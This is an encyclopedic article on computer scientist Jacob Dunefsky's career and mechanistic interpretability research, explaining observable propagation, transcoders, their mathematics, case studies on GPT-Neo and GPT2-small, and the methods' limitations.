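# Jacob Dunefsky: career and research in mechanistic interpretability

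## Education, early work and collaborators

Jacob Dunefsky is a computer scientist who works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network's computation into parts a person can understand. Dunefsky studies large language models, which produce text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. Engineers design the training process, but training sets the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, and nobody knows in advance what procedure those weights will carry out. On a personal home page, as of December 2025, Dunefsky described the aim of the research as understanding "why AI does what it does" and keeping it from doing harm.

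Dunefsky is best known for observable propagation, a way of finding features from a model's weights developed with Arman Cohan, and for a study of transcoders written with Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda. The transcoder study showed how to trace a model's computation through layers that had been hard to trace. ML Anthology, a bibliography of machine learning research, lists the observable propagation paper under ICML 2024 and the transcoder paper under NeurIPS 2024, two of the field's main conferences.

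### From medical software to systems research

In high school, Dunefsky began writing software for researchers. From June 2016 to January 2020, as an intern at the Burke Medical Research Institute, Dunefsky built WellPATH, an Android app for older patients at risk of suicide. Patients used it alongside regular therapy. The app prompted them to report their state of mind and guided them through techniques for handling suicidal thoughts on the spot. It also had scheduled check-ins and played video messages from their therapists. Psychologists at Stanford, Johns Hopkins and Weill Cornell used WellPATH in clinical trials.

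Dunefsky's older listed publications include a 2021 paper on the WellPATH app, coauthored with Kiosses and colleagues in *The American Journal of Geriatric Psychiatry*. Twelve middle-aged and older adults used the app during a twelve-week course of psychotherapy after a suicide-related hospital stay. Patients and therapists reported high satisfaction, and the patients in two case studies reported fewer negative emotions after using the app's techniques. Twelve people are too few to show whether the app works, and Kiosses and colleagues called for a larger trial.

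A more mathematical paper, published in *Biological Cybernetics* in 2020, had Kuelbs and Dunefsky as co-first authors and Monga and Moehlis as coauthors. It studied deep brain stimulation, which treats Parkinson's disease and some other disorders with electrical pulses to the brain. Nobody fully understands why the treatment helps. Several theoretical studies had suggested that regular pulses split a population of rhythmically firing neurons into clusters, with the neurons in each cluster firing together and different clusters firing at different times. How the clusters form depends in a complicated way on the frequency and strength of the pulses, so the four authors simplified the problem by tracking each neuron's phase, its position in the firing cycle. Each pulse changes the phase according to a fixed rule, and applying the rule repeatedly shows where the phases gather. This let them study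 how many clusters form, whether they are stable and which starting phases lead to which cluster. They then extended the analysis to pulses with alternating properties, which would give designers of the treatment more settings to adjust.

From February to September 2021, during a gap semester and the following summer, Dunefsky was a research intern in Yale's FLINT group, which develops tools for building large certified software systems. The group was applying its methods to self-driving cars, where a small bug can be fatal. Dunefsky wrote a controller that drove a simulated car along a highway, and then a separate safety controller that ran in a protected area of the processor. When the car came too close to an obstacle, the safety controller cut the throttle and applied the brakes. Much of the work was getting data from the simulator to the safety controller over an emulated serial cable,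 and Dunefsky had to modify the hardware emulator's source code to fix one bug.

Dunefsky then spent two summers at IBM Research, both in its Hybrid Cloud division. In 2022 Dunefsky worked on a debugger for KAR, an IBM system for running applications whose parts sit on different machines and communicate by messages. Developers of such applications usually rely on logs. The debugger let them pause a single component or the whole application when a chosen message arrived, inspect its state, and step through a chain of calls. It could also detect deadlocks, in which components wait for one another forever. Dunefsky and the IBM team believed it was the first debugger of its kind for distributed applications. During the 2023 internship, which focused on chip design, Dunefsky built benchmarks that imitated optical proximity correction, a heavy computation that adjusts a chip's pattern so that it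 prints correctly, and ran experiments to find which software architectures suited this kind of workload.

Also in August 2022, Dunefsky was first author of a networking paper at a workshop of the ACM SIGCOMM conference. Some sciences produce so much data that moving it between sites is itself a research problem. The ten authors analyzed FTS, the software that manages transfers on the largest network for such data, and found that it used the network inefficiently and gave operators too little control over resources. They proposed Transport Control Networking, in which the network and the applications coordinate and a general optimization method is used to decide how to allocate transfers, and reported an early evaluation of the design.

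Dunefsky received a combined B.S. and M.S. in computer science from Yale in December 2023. The first version of the observable propagation paper appeared later that month. Its coauthor, Arman Cohan, a Yale computer scientist who specializes in natural language processing, later became Dunefsky's doctoral adviser.

### MATS and the doctorate

By then Dunefsky had also found a second mentor, Neel Nanda, through the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars program (MATS). Nanda, a mechanistic interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, had already released small language models for others to study. MATS matches people who are new to research with established mentors in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), AI governance and security. According to its website, the program runs for twelve weeks in Berkeley, California, and selected scholars can extend it by six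 to twelve months in London. Dunefsky took part in MATS 5.0, in winter 2023–2024, and in the extension that followed. The website lists the transcoder paper by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda among its fellows' work.

Philippe Chlenski worked on the project as a fellow scholar. Chlenski had graduated from Yale in 2018 after studying mathematics and philosophy, and was partway through a computer science PhD at Columbia under Itsik Pe'er when the program began. Chlenski's doctoral work included *Non-Euclidean Representation Learning with Applications to Metagenomics* (2025), which adapted machine learning methods to curved spaces and applied them to data on microbial communities. Chlenski joined Meta in September 2025, where the job includes building interpretability tools for Captum, an open-source software library.

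Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda first published their results on April 30, 2024, in *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. They released the trained transcoders and the code with the post. The full paper, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, followed on June 17, with Dunefsky and Chlenski as equal contributors. Funding came from AI Safety Support, an organization that helps people work on AI safety, and from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker concerned with risks to humanity's long-term prospects, which supported Dunefsky during the work.

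After MATS, Dunefsky began a PhD at Yale under Cohan and was still a doctoral student there in December 2025. That year the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) accepted a paper by Dunefsky and Cohan on steering vectors, which change a model's behavior when added to its activations. According to Dunefsky, steering vectors trained on a single example can produce generalized changes in behaviors that matter for safety. Dunefsky has since been working on evaluating steering vectors without labeled data and on amplifying their effect with only a little labeled data.

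### How a language model computes

At MATS, Dunefsky and Chlenski studied GELU-1L, one of Nanda's small language models. Its training text was about four-fifths web pages and one-fifth Python code. Like other language models, GELU-1L splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a starting vector, or list of numbers, called its embedding. It has a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and uses vectors of 512 numbers.

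GELU-1L is a transformer, the standard design for language models. In a transformer, each token has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every attention layer and MLP layer adds its output. A matrix then converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A higher score means the model gives that token a higher probability of coming next. Since the final vector is a sum, a researcher can ask how much each layer contributed to a given score.

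Attention layers carry information from one token to another. Each consists of several attention heads, eight in GELU-1L, and each head has two parts that researchers can study separately. The QK circuit determines which tokens the head looks at. For the token at position *j*, it produces a weight *a*ᵢⱼ for every token *i* up to that point, and these weights add up to 1. The OV circuit determines what the head copies from those tokens. It is a single matrix, *W*ₒᵥ, which multiplies each token's vector *x*ᵢ. Leaving aside a rescaling step before the layer, the head adds this to the residual stream at position *j*:

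Σᵢ *a*ᵢⱼ *W*ₒᵥ *x*ᵢ

The weights depend on the tokens in a complicated, nonlinear way. Observable propagation relies on the rest being linear when one treats the weights as fixed. The contributions of different tokens then add up, and ordinary matrix algebra is enough to trace them.

MLP layers are harder. An MLP layer (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately through a layer of neurons, of which GELU-1L has 1,024. A neuron multiplies the incoming vector by its own list of weights, adds up the results, and passes the total through a nonlinear function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to about zero. Each neuron then adds its own output vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. In symbols, with σ for the nonlinear function:

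MLP(*x*) = *W*₂ σ(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *b*₂

Because of σ, a neuron's response to two things at once may not equal the sum of its responses to each, so no single matrix can reproduce the layer's output for every input.

Researchers describe what a model represents or uses as feature vectors, which are directions in the space of its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). Multiplying a feature vector and the activations entry by entry and adding the results gives their dot product, which measures how strongly the feature is present. A circuit is a small subgraph of the computation responsible for a particular behavior. The model GELU-1L has a feature that tends to respond to the phrase "it is" after punctuation. Dunefsky and colleagues found that this feature depends on the embedding of "is", which reaches the MLP layer directly through the residual stream, and on information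 from an "It" just before, which one attention head brings in.

Much early work on circuits treated whole attention heads and whole MLP layers as the components. A model has few of these, so each one takes part in many unrelated computations, and knowing that a layer matters for some behavior doesn't explain what it does there. Single neurons are a finer unit, but the standard view when Dunefsky entered the field was that most are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation was superposition. A model can use far more concepts than it has neurons, and any one passage of text involves only a few of them. A space with hundreds of dimensions has room for a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions, so a model can give each concept its own direction with only slight interference between them. Each direction involves many neurons, so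 each neuron helps represent many concepts.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to recover the separate directions. An SAE is a network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features at a time. Given an activation vector *x*, it computes a much longer list of feature activations *z*, and from them a reconstruction *x̂*:

*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*ₐ*z* + *b*ₐ

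ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of *W*ₐ is the feature vector that one entry of *z* activates. Training minimizes ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ|*z*ᵢ|. The first term penalizes bad reconstructions and the second penalizes using many features at once, so a larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Nanda's SAE for GELU-1L has 16,384 features for the model's 1,024 neurons. Researchers usually interpret a feature by collecting the passages on which it is most active and looking for what they have in common.

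An SAE on an MLP layer's output shows which features are present but not how the layer computed them, and a typical feature draws on too many neurons to examine one by one. Dunefsky and Chlenski spent a two-week sprint at MATS on this problem. Chlenski describes their approach as using linear approximations. For one token in one prompt, they took the gradient of a feature's activation with respect to the MLP layer's input, treating the layer as if it were linear near that point. This gave them a matching feature vector in the residual stream, which they could compare with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary to see which tokens should activate the feature.

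The strongest examples of one GELU-1L feature suggested that it responded to an opening parenthesis followed by a quotation mark, a common sequence in Python code. The comparison with the embeddings suggested that it also responded to the Hindi character ह, and it did, though the strongest examples did not show this. For a feature that responds to the "'t" in words like "don't", the approximation was misleading. It suggested that attention was irrelevant, but attention appeared to matter when Dunefsky and colleagues substituted activations from other inputs, a more reliable test. They examined only five features and chose most of them because they looked interesting, so these cases give little idea of how often the approximation fails. They spent the rest of their time at MATS working on transcoders, which remove the need to approximate the MLP layer separately for each input.

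## Observable propagation: finding features from a model's weights

Observable propagation is a method for finding the feature vectors that a language model uses in a particular task. It works backwards from the model's output through the weights, so it needs very few example texts, and sometimes none. Dunefsky introduced it in an online post that described it as work in progress. Dunefsky and Cohan developed the theory further and tested it on more data in *Observable Propagation* (2023).

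The usual alternative is probing. A researcher runs the model on many labeled examples, such as sentences with male names and sentences with female names, and trains a simple classifier or regression on the activations. The trained weights serve as the feature vector. Probing needs labeled data, and it can find a direction that only correlates with what the model uses.

### From a task to a feature vector

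To study how a model chooses between "she" and "he", researchers often subtract one token's score from the other's. Dunefsky's starting point was to treat this subtraction as a mathematical object in its own right. Let *s* be the list of scores for all the tokens in the vocabulary. Let *n* be a list of the same length, with 1 in the place for "she", −1 in the place for "he" and 0 everywhere else. Then:

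*n* · *s* = score("she") − score("he")

If the result is 2, the model gives "she" about seven times the probability of "he". Dunefsky calls *n* an observable, a term borrowed from quantum mechanics. Any linear function of the scores is an observable, so one observable can cover several tokens, for example by adding the scores of three occupations and subtracting those of three others.

Suppose the whole model were one matrix *W*, which turned an activation vector *x* into the scores *Wx*. Then:

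*n* · (*Wx*) = (*W*ᵀ*n*) · *x*

Here *W*ᵀ is *W* with its rows and columns swapped. The right-hand side is the dot product of the input *x* with a fixed vector, *W*ᵀ*n*, which is therefore the feature vector for the task. The more strongly this vector is present in *x*, the more the model favors "she".

An attention head comes close to this simple case. With its attention held fixed, only the OV matrix *W*ₒᵥ remains. If *U* is the model's final matrix, which produces the scores, the feature vector for the head's direct effect on the output is:

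(*U* *W*ₒᵥ)ᵀ *n*

A head can also affect the output through later heads. If a head with OV matrix *A* feeds a later head with OV matrix *B*, the feature vector for that path is (*UBA*)ᵀ*n*. Longer chains add more matrices to the product, and none of these calculations requires running the model.

Dunefsky and Cohan use a linear approximation for MLP layers. If *y* is the feature vector they have already found for the output of a layer *f*, the feature vector for its input is the gradient of *y* · *f*(*x*) at a chosen point. Where the layer's response levels off, the gradient poorly predicts its behavior elsewhere. They therefore take one input for which the layer favors "she" and another for which it favors "he", and use a point on the line between them where it favors neither. They can then work backwards through earlier layers, much as Dunefsky later did with transcoders.

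### Lengths, directions and coupling

Before each layer, and again before the final matrix, many transformers apply LayerNorm. This operation subtracts the average from a vector's entries and rescales the result to a standard length. It isn't linear, but Dunefsky and Cohan proved that under certain assumptions it hardly changes a feature vector's direction. Taking the gradient through LayerNorm removes two components of the feature vector, one along the vector of all ones and one along the centered input, and divides what is left by the centered input's length. In a space with many dimensions, a random vector has only a tiny part of its length along any two given directions. If the feature vector is a random draw from a normal distribution in *d* dimensions, with *d* at least 8, the expected angle between the old direction and the new one is less than:

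2 arccos √(1 − 1/(*d* − 1))

For a model with vectors of 2,048 numbers, this is about 2.5 degrees.

Real feature vectors aren't random, and one that pointed mostly along the input would rotate much more. The theorem also omits the learned scaling factors that follow LayerNorm in practice, although Dunefsky and Cohan found these were nearly equal in the model they studied. When they computed three feature vectors with and without LayerNorm, the directions differed by about two to four degrees. The vectors' lengths change much more, because they depend on the length of the input, which varies widely between layers.

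The length of a head's feature vector gives a first guess at how important the head is. If nothing else is known about the inputs, a longer vector should produce larger dot products and so a larger effect on the observable.

Dunefsky also wanted to predict how a model's behavior on one task relates to its behavior on another. Suppose two observables have feature vectors *y*₁ and *y*₂ at the same place in the model. The coupling coefficient from *y*₁ to *y*₂ is:

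*C*(*y*₁, *y*₂) = (*y*₁ · *y*₂) / ‖*y*₁‖²

If an input's dot product with *y*₁ is *k*, its expected dot product with *y*₂ is *k* times this coefficient. The proof assumes that all inputs with the same length and the same *k* are equally likely.

As an invented two-dimensional example, suppose *y*₁ = (2, 0) and *y*₂ = (1, 1). The coupling coefficient is 2/4 = 0.5, so an input whose dot product with *y*₁ is 6 should have a dot product of 3 with *y*₂ on average. If the input has length 5, it must be either (3, 4) or (3, −4), and the actual values are 7 and −1. Their average matches the prediction, but each value is 4 away from it. If *y*₂ is instead (1.5, 0.1), which points almost the same way as *y*₁, the coefficient is 0.75, the prediction is 4.5 and the actual values are 4.9 and 4.1. The coefficient is therefore most useful when the two vectors have a high cosine similarity, which is 1 for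 vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

### Predicting pronouns

Dunefsky first tried the method on GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open model with 24 layers of 16 attention heads each. One set of prompts, of the form "So, [NAME] really is a great friend, isn't", led the model to choose between "she" and "he". Another set led it to choose between "her" and "him". The post used ten male and ten female names.

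For "she" minus "he", the heads with the longest feature vectors were 18.11 (head 11 in layer 18), 17.14, 13.11 and 15.13. Dunefsky compared this ranking with activation patching, which replaces a head's activations with those from another prompt and measures how much the output changes. The three most important heads by that test were 17.14, 13.11 and 15.13, all among the four picked from 384 using the weights. Head 18.11 was a false positive. Dunefsky suspected that it would have had a large effect if it had attended to the right tokens. "Her" minus "him" gave the same four heads by length and the same top three by patching.

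The two tasks also had nearly the same feature vectors at these four heads, with cosine similarities from 0.94 to 0.99. This wasn't inevitable, since the similarity was only 0.57 when Dunefsky traced the two observables back through the final matrix alone. Based on the coupling coefficient at head 17.14, the dot product for "her" minus "him" should be 0.671 times the one for "she" minus "he". A line fitted to the values from the prompts had a slope of 0.678.

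For the paper, Dunefsky and Cohan repeated the coupling test on about a million tokens of ordinary text from the Pile, a large public dataset. The prediction for head 17.14 was 0.712 and the fitted slope was 0.769, a looser match than in the post. For the other two heads, the predictions were within 0.02 of the fitted slopes. Dunefsky and Cohan also ranked the heads with a different form of patching, and the same three ranked highest.

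### Occupational bias

Given a prompt such as "My friend [NAME] is an excellent", GPT-Neo-1.3B tends to predict "nurse" after a female name and "programmer" after a male one. Dunefsky and Cohan defined an observable that adds the scores for "nurse", "teacher" and "secretary" and subtracts those for "programmer", "engineer" and "doctor". By patching on a single pair of prompts, they identified paths that begin at the name and pass through heads 6.6 and 9.1. Along these paths, the feature vector for occupations had a cosine similarity of 0.966 with the one for "she" minus "he", or 0.977 when they included an early MLP layer. They concluded that the model uses the same information about gender to predict pronouns and occupations.

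They checked this on 600 prompts built from 200 common names. The dot product with the occupation feature accounted for 88% of the variation in the model's preference between the two groups of occupations. On text from the Pile, the feature was most active on female names such as "Rita" and "Catherine" and least active on words such as "husband", "brother" and "his", which also suggests that it is a gender feature.

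If the feature is shared, removing the bias could damage the model's grammar. To test this, Dunefsky and Cohan took the prompts with male names and added enough of the feature to match paired prompts with female names. If the output depended only on this feature, and linearly, the average occupation score would have risen from −2.9 to 5.0, the average for female names. It rose only to −0.5. Adding twice as much raised it to 4.9, more than tripling the effect, so the linear approximation is clearly rough here. A score near 5 means that the model strongly favors "nurse", "teacher" and "secretary" for men, so the doubled change replaced one stereotype with the other. It also made the model favor "she" after male names.

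In the earlier post, Dunefsky had been more hopeful about reducing bias. By trial and error, Dunefsky had found a few vectors that reduced the preference for "nurse" over "programmer" while increasing the preference for "actress" over "actor". The best one lowered the first preference by 3.6 and raised the second by 2.8 on average. These vectors came from heads where the coupling between the two tasks was negative, so this result doesn't contradict the paper's result. But Dunefsky called it preliminary, and it covered only a small set of names and one prompt template.

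### Comparison with probing

Dunefsky and Cohan compared observable propagation with two ways of finding a feature vector from labeled examples. The first was regression, and the second subtracted the average activation for one class from the average for the other. Besides the pronoun task, they tested whether the vectors could predict the model's choice between "Democrat" and "Republican" after the names of 80 politicians, and distinguish C code from Python code. For the code task, their observable was the score for "):" minus the score for "){", because the first line of a function typically ends with "):" in Python and "){" in C.

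| Task | Observable propagation | Regression | Difference of averages | Labeled examples used by the trained methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns (*r*²) | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.899 | 60 prompts |
| Political party (*r*²) | 0.427 | 0.295 | 0.061 | 60 prompts |
| C or Python (AUC) | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.905 | 50 code snippets |

The *r*² figures give the share of variation in the model's output that the feature accounts for. AUC is the chance that the feature correctly orders a random pair of snippets, one from each language. On pronouns and code, regression needed 50 or 60 labeled examples to match a vector that needed none for training. Avoiding that labeling is useful, but 60 examples is not many, and these results give no reason to expect an advantage when labels are plentiful. The party comparison is also uneven, because Dunefsky and Cohan scored regression on politicians it hadn't seen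 in training but scored observable propagation on all 80.

### How heads choose where to look

Observable propagation holds each head's attention fixed, so it can't explain why a head attends to one token rather than another, as head 18.11 illustrates. The close match on a million tokens doesn't address this limitation, because that test compares two dot products at the same token and doesn't involve attention.

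In the post, Dunefsky called this the method's biggest limitation. Dunefsky was very confident that the method accurately describes the OV circuits of transformers without MLP layers, and somewhat confident that the lengths of feature vectors can be used to make good educated guesses about which heads matter. Dunefsky still considered it an open question how much one must understand QK circuits to understand a transformer. As a partial check, Dunefsky added and subtracted large multiples of the pronoun feature vectors while letting attention respond normally. All six vectors moved the output in the expected direction, but the size of the effect varied greatly between heads and often between adding and subtracting.

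In the paper, Dunefsky and Cohan gave a stronger defense, arguing that QK circuits only move information around, while the model computes with that information in OV circuits. On this view, one can learn what information makes a model predict one token over another by studying its OV circuits.

Later evidence counts against this as a general claim. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their team's earlier circuit-tracing method had also held attention fixed, and they reported that this left out the crux of the computation for many prompts. The model answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Different heads attended to the word "banana" and carried information from it in the two cases, depending on whether the color matched the fruit.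 Kamath and colleagues flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No" by changing the color features that these heads' attention depended on, so the choice between the two tokens depended on QK circuits. The defense is more plausible for Dunefsky's pronoun prompts, where a single name supplies the information about gender and the rest of the sentence stays the same.

Explaining attention requires a function of two tokens, the one attending and the one attended to. Dunefsky had suggested extending observables to functions of several vectors, but hadn't worked out how. Kamath and colleagues split the score behind each attention weight into contributions from pairs of features, one from each token. This doesn't fully explain why a head attends to a particular token, because the attention weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a similar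 split that uses pairs of components from the model's weights, which is closer to Dunefsky's approach. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead looks for small sets of directions in which the two tokens' features must align to produce a high score.

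## Transcoders: tracing circuits through MLP layers

A transcoder is a wide, sparsely active network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders to trace how features in one layer of a language model activate features in later layers. Observable propagation and the two-week sprint at MATS had both relied on gradients to trace features through MLP layers, and the sprint exposed several weaknesses of that approach.

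### Where gradients failed

With the "'t" feature, the gradient had understated the role of attention. In one example, attention to earlier tokens contributed only 0.34 by the gradient's measure, but the feature's activation changed by 1.12 when Dunefsky and Chlenski replaced the attention layer's output with its output from another prompt. One possible reason is that the replacement includes the MLP layer's nonlinear effects, which the gradient leaves out.

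Dunefsky and Chlenski found a clearer failure in GELU-2L, a two-layer relative of GELU-1L. One of its features responds to the quotation mark that opens a value in a Python dictionary. The gradient wrongly predicted that the token "VERY" would also activate this feature. When they moved the input gradually from the quotation mark's embedding toward that of "VERY", the activation rose at first, as the gradient predicted, but then began to fall.

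The gradient also changed from one input to another. Dunefsky and Chlenski computed it for the same feature at 48 inputs. The gradients at the 24 inputs that activated the feature most had an average cosine similarity of 0.70 with each other. The average similarity between those gradients and the ones at the other 24 inputs was 0.11. The gradient at one strongly activating input could therefore help describe the layer's behavior on similar inputs, but not in general.

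### What a transcoder is

A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE. It computes its feature activations *z* from the MLP layer's input *x* with the same formula, and its output is:

TC(*x*) = *W*ₐ*z* + *b*ₐ

Each feature has two vectors. Its encoder vector *e*ᵢ is a row of *W*ₑ and determines how active the feature is on a given input. Its decoder vector *d*ᵢ is a column of *W*ₐ, and the transcoder adds it to the output in proportion to the feature's activation. Training minimizes:

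‖MLP(*x*) − TC(*x*)‖² + λ Σ|*z*ᵢ|

A transcoder is trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, whereas an SAE is trained to reproduce its own input. They are otherwise the same, including the penalty on active features.

Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector at the MLP layer's input and a decoder vector at its output, so a researcher tracing a circuit backwards can go from the decoder vector to the encoder vector without examining the layer's neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues compared SAEs to a debugger that reads a program's variables at chosen points, and transcoders to a tool that replaces a subroutine with a version people can understand.

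*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Dunefsky and colleagues, describes transcoders as proposed but not explored by Templeton and colleagues and Li and colleagues. The name was already circulating at MATS, and Dunefsky and colleagues did not know who had coined it. A later comparison by other researchers, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), also credits the two earlier groups with the proposal and describes the work by Dunefsky and colleagues as the first rigorous evaluation.

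Nanda supervised the project and had the initial idea of using transcoders to reverse-engineer features. Dunefsky worked out the mathematics of the circuit analysis, wrote the code, and ran the case studies and experiments. Chlenski trained the twelve transcoders for GPT2-small, one per layer, and searched for good training settings.

### How one feature activates another

Suppose feature *i* belongs to a transcoder in an early layer and feature *j* to one in a later layer. If the early transcoder is accurate, the early MLP layer's output is roughly the sum of *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ over all its features, plus a fixed vector. The layer adds this output to the residual stream, so it becomes part of the later layer's input. Feature *j* takes the dot product of that input with its encoder vector *e*ⱼ. Since the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, the direct contribution of feature *i* to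 feature *j* is:

*z*ᵢ (*d*ᵢ · *e*ⱼ)

The first factor, *z*ᵢ, depends on the text the model is processing. The second is input-invariant because it depends only on the weights. It gives how much one unit of activation in feature *i* affects feature *j*. The calculation treats LayerNorm's rescaling as a constant.

The corresponding formula for SAE features multiplies *z*ᵢ by a gradient through the MLP layer, and that gradient changes with the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* illustrates the drawback with the example of a feature for Polish surnames. A test on one prompt might show that this feature activates some later feature, but not whether a feature for English surnames could do the same, or whether the Polish feature is sometimes active without activating the later one.

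In an invented example of how the two factors work together, an early "surname" feature has the decoder vector (2, 1) and an early "year" feature has (0, 3). A later feature has the encoder vector (1, 2) and a bias of −5, and nothing else in the residual stream affects it. The surname feature's connection to the later feature is 2×1 + 1×2 = 4, and the year feature's is 0×1 + 3×2 = 6.

| Input | Surname activation | Year activation | Surname contribution | Year contribution | Later feature's activation |
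|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 7 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 9 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The connections of 4 and 6 are the same for every input. The year feature has the stronger connection, but it contributes nothing on input A because it isn't active there. On input C, the surname feature adds 4 to the later feature, which is not enough to overcome the bias, so ReLU turns the total of −1 into zero.

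The same calculation works for the model's vocabulary. If the columns of a matrix *E* are the token embeddings, then *E*ᵀ*e*ⱼ scores how strongly each token's embedding directly activates feature *j*. Dunefsky and colleagues call this list of scores a de-embedding, and they can compute it from the weights without looking at any text. For one feature in GPT2-small's first MLP layer, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to surnames, mainly Polish ones.

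To follow a feature back through an attention head, Dunefsky and colleagues reused the approach from observable propagation. They held the head's attention weights fixed and multiplied the feature's encoder vector by the transposed OV matrix. If the head gives a token the weight *a*, and that token's vector before the attention layer is *x*, the token's contribution through the head is:

*a* (*W*ₒᵥᵀ *e*ⱼ) · *x*

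The vector *W*ₒᵥᵀ*e*ⱼ then takes the place of the encoder vector, and they can compare it with decoder vectors from still earlier layers.

### Building a circuit

On a given input, these formulas assign a contribution to every earlier feature and attention head. Tracing every possible path would quickly become unmanageable, so Dunefsky and colleagues used a greedy search, which keeps only the most promising paths at each step:

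1. Start from one feature on one token, and calculate the direct contribution of each earlier feature and head.
2. Keep the *k* largest contributors. Each forms a path with the starting feature.
3. For each of these paths, find the *k* largest contributors to its earliest part. This gives *k*² longer paths.
4. Keep the *k* most important paths and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the paths are as long as desired, then merge them into one graph.

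A component that appears in several paths receives the sum of its contributions to them. Dunefsky and colleagues also added error nodes to the graph, which account for the transcoders' inaccuracies, the bias terms and the discarded paths. These nodes make the totals balance but don't explain anything. A greedy search can discard a path that would have become important later. In a case study of a feature that mostly responds to the word "caught", the researchers found a situation where the search missed part of the model's behavior.

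### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Dunefsky and colleagues expected transcoders to be worse than SAEs at finding sparse, understandable features, because a transcoder also has to account for the MLP layer's computation. They tested this by rating features from Pythia-410M, an open model with about 410 million parameters. They took 50 random features from a transcoder in layer 15 and 50 from an SAE on the same layer's input, shuffled them, and looked for a pattern in the text that most activated each one. They didn't see which network a feature came from until they had rated all 100.

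They judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. Another eight from each network were possibly interpretable, which left one uninterpretable transcoder feature and four uninterpretable SAE features. A difference of three in samples of 50 could easily be due to chance, so the result supports the view that the two kinds of features are about equally interpretable. Among the interpretable features, six from the transcoder and 16 from the SAE seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context.

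They also compared the accuracy of transcoders and SAEs on GPT2-small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. For each model, they trained several of each with different values of λ. They then replaced one MLP layer's output with each network's output and measured the model's loss, or how poorly it predicts the next token, on 3.2 million tokens of web text. For a given average number of active features, the loss with transcoders was about the same as with SAEs or lower.

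The comparison may favor transcoders, because Dunefsky and colleagues chose the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, by testing transcoders and then used it for both. They lacked the computing power to tune it separately, although they tried different values of λ for each. The test on GPT2-small also can show only small differences between networks, because replacing layer 8's output with its average over the dataset, which removes everything specific to the input, raised the loss by only about a tenth of a nat (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) or less. Dunefsky and colleagues suspected that GPT2-small has backup circuits because its training used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

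Tracing a circuit usually involves transcoders in many layers, so errors in all of them matter. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced all twelve MLP layers in GPT2-small with transcoders, the loss rose from 3.59 to 4.23 nats. This means the altered model assigned the correct next token about 53% of the probability that the original did, on a geometric average. The team considered this decent fidelity for replacing every layer at once, but it is a substantial drop in accuracy. Leaving the first and last MLP layers intact reduced the loss to 4.06. The researchers trained and tested these transcoders on 128-token passages and expected worse results on longer ones.

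### Interpreting features without reading the text

Dunefsky and colleagues used blind case studies to test whether they could work out what a feature does from circuit analysis, without the usual reading of passages that activate it. They could examine de-embeddings and the connections between features on a particular input, but not the input's tokens. They hoped this would also prevent confirmation bias, since someone who already knows what a feature responds to can easily find a circuit that seems to fit.

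One study concerned feature 355 in GPT2-small's layer 8 transcoder. Dunefsky and colleagues knew only that the feature was highly active on token 37 of a certain passage. The greedy search traced its activation to several tokens:

- Token 37 contributed through two early features whose de-embeddings consisted mainly of semicolons.
- Token 36 contributed through a feature for years such as 1973 and 1967.
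- Token 35 contributed through a layer 6 feature. Its strongest connections in the weights were to early features for Polish and English surnames.
- Token 31 contributed through a feature whose top token was an opening parenthesis.

They guessed that feature 355 responds to semicolons in academic citations, where a semicolon separates one author and year from the next. A second passage gave a similar circuit, with a small contribution from a feature for tokens such as "Retrieved", "Neuroscience" and "Springer". They then read the most strongly activating passages, which confirmed the guess. But at lower activations, the feature also responded to semicolons in other parentheses. They had missed this in the blind study, which started from strongly activating passages.

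In their April 2024 post, Dunefsky and colleagues also reported that they had failed to work out what one feature responds to (economic statistics) before reading its examples. Of the nine blind case studies in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, five succeeded, two mostly succeeded and two failed. These results are good evidence that the circuits contain useful information about what features do, but nine cases from a small model can't establish a reliable success rate.

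### The greater-than circuit

Dunefsky and colleagues also reexamined a behavior that other researchers had already traced, which gave them a known circuit to compare with their own results. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT2-small tends to continue with a number greater than 37. Michael Hanna and colleagues had found that MLP layer 10 is important for this behavior and had studied the layer's neurons.

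They used 100 prompts, one for each two-digit starting year. Their circuit also ran through layer 10, which received information about the starting year from an attention head in layer 9. They then tested how well the model did the task with only the most important transcoder features in layer 10, and compared this with keeping the same number of the original layer's neurons. The model did better with transcoder features when they kept fewer than 24 features or neurons.

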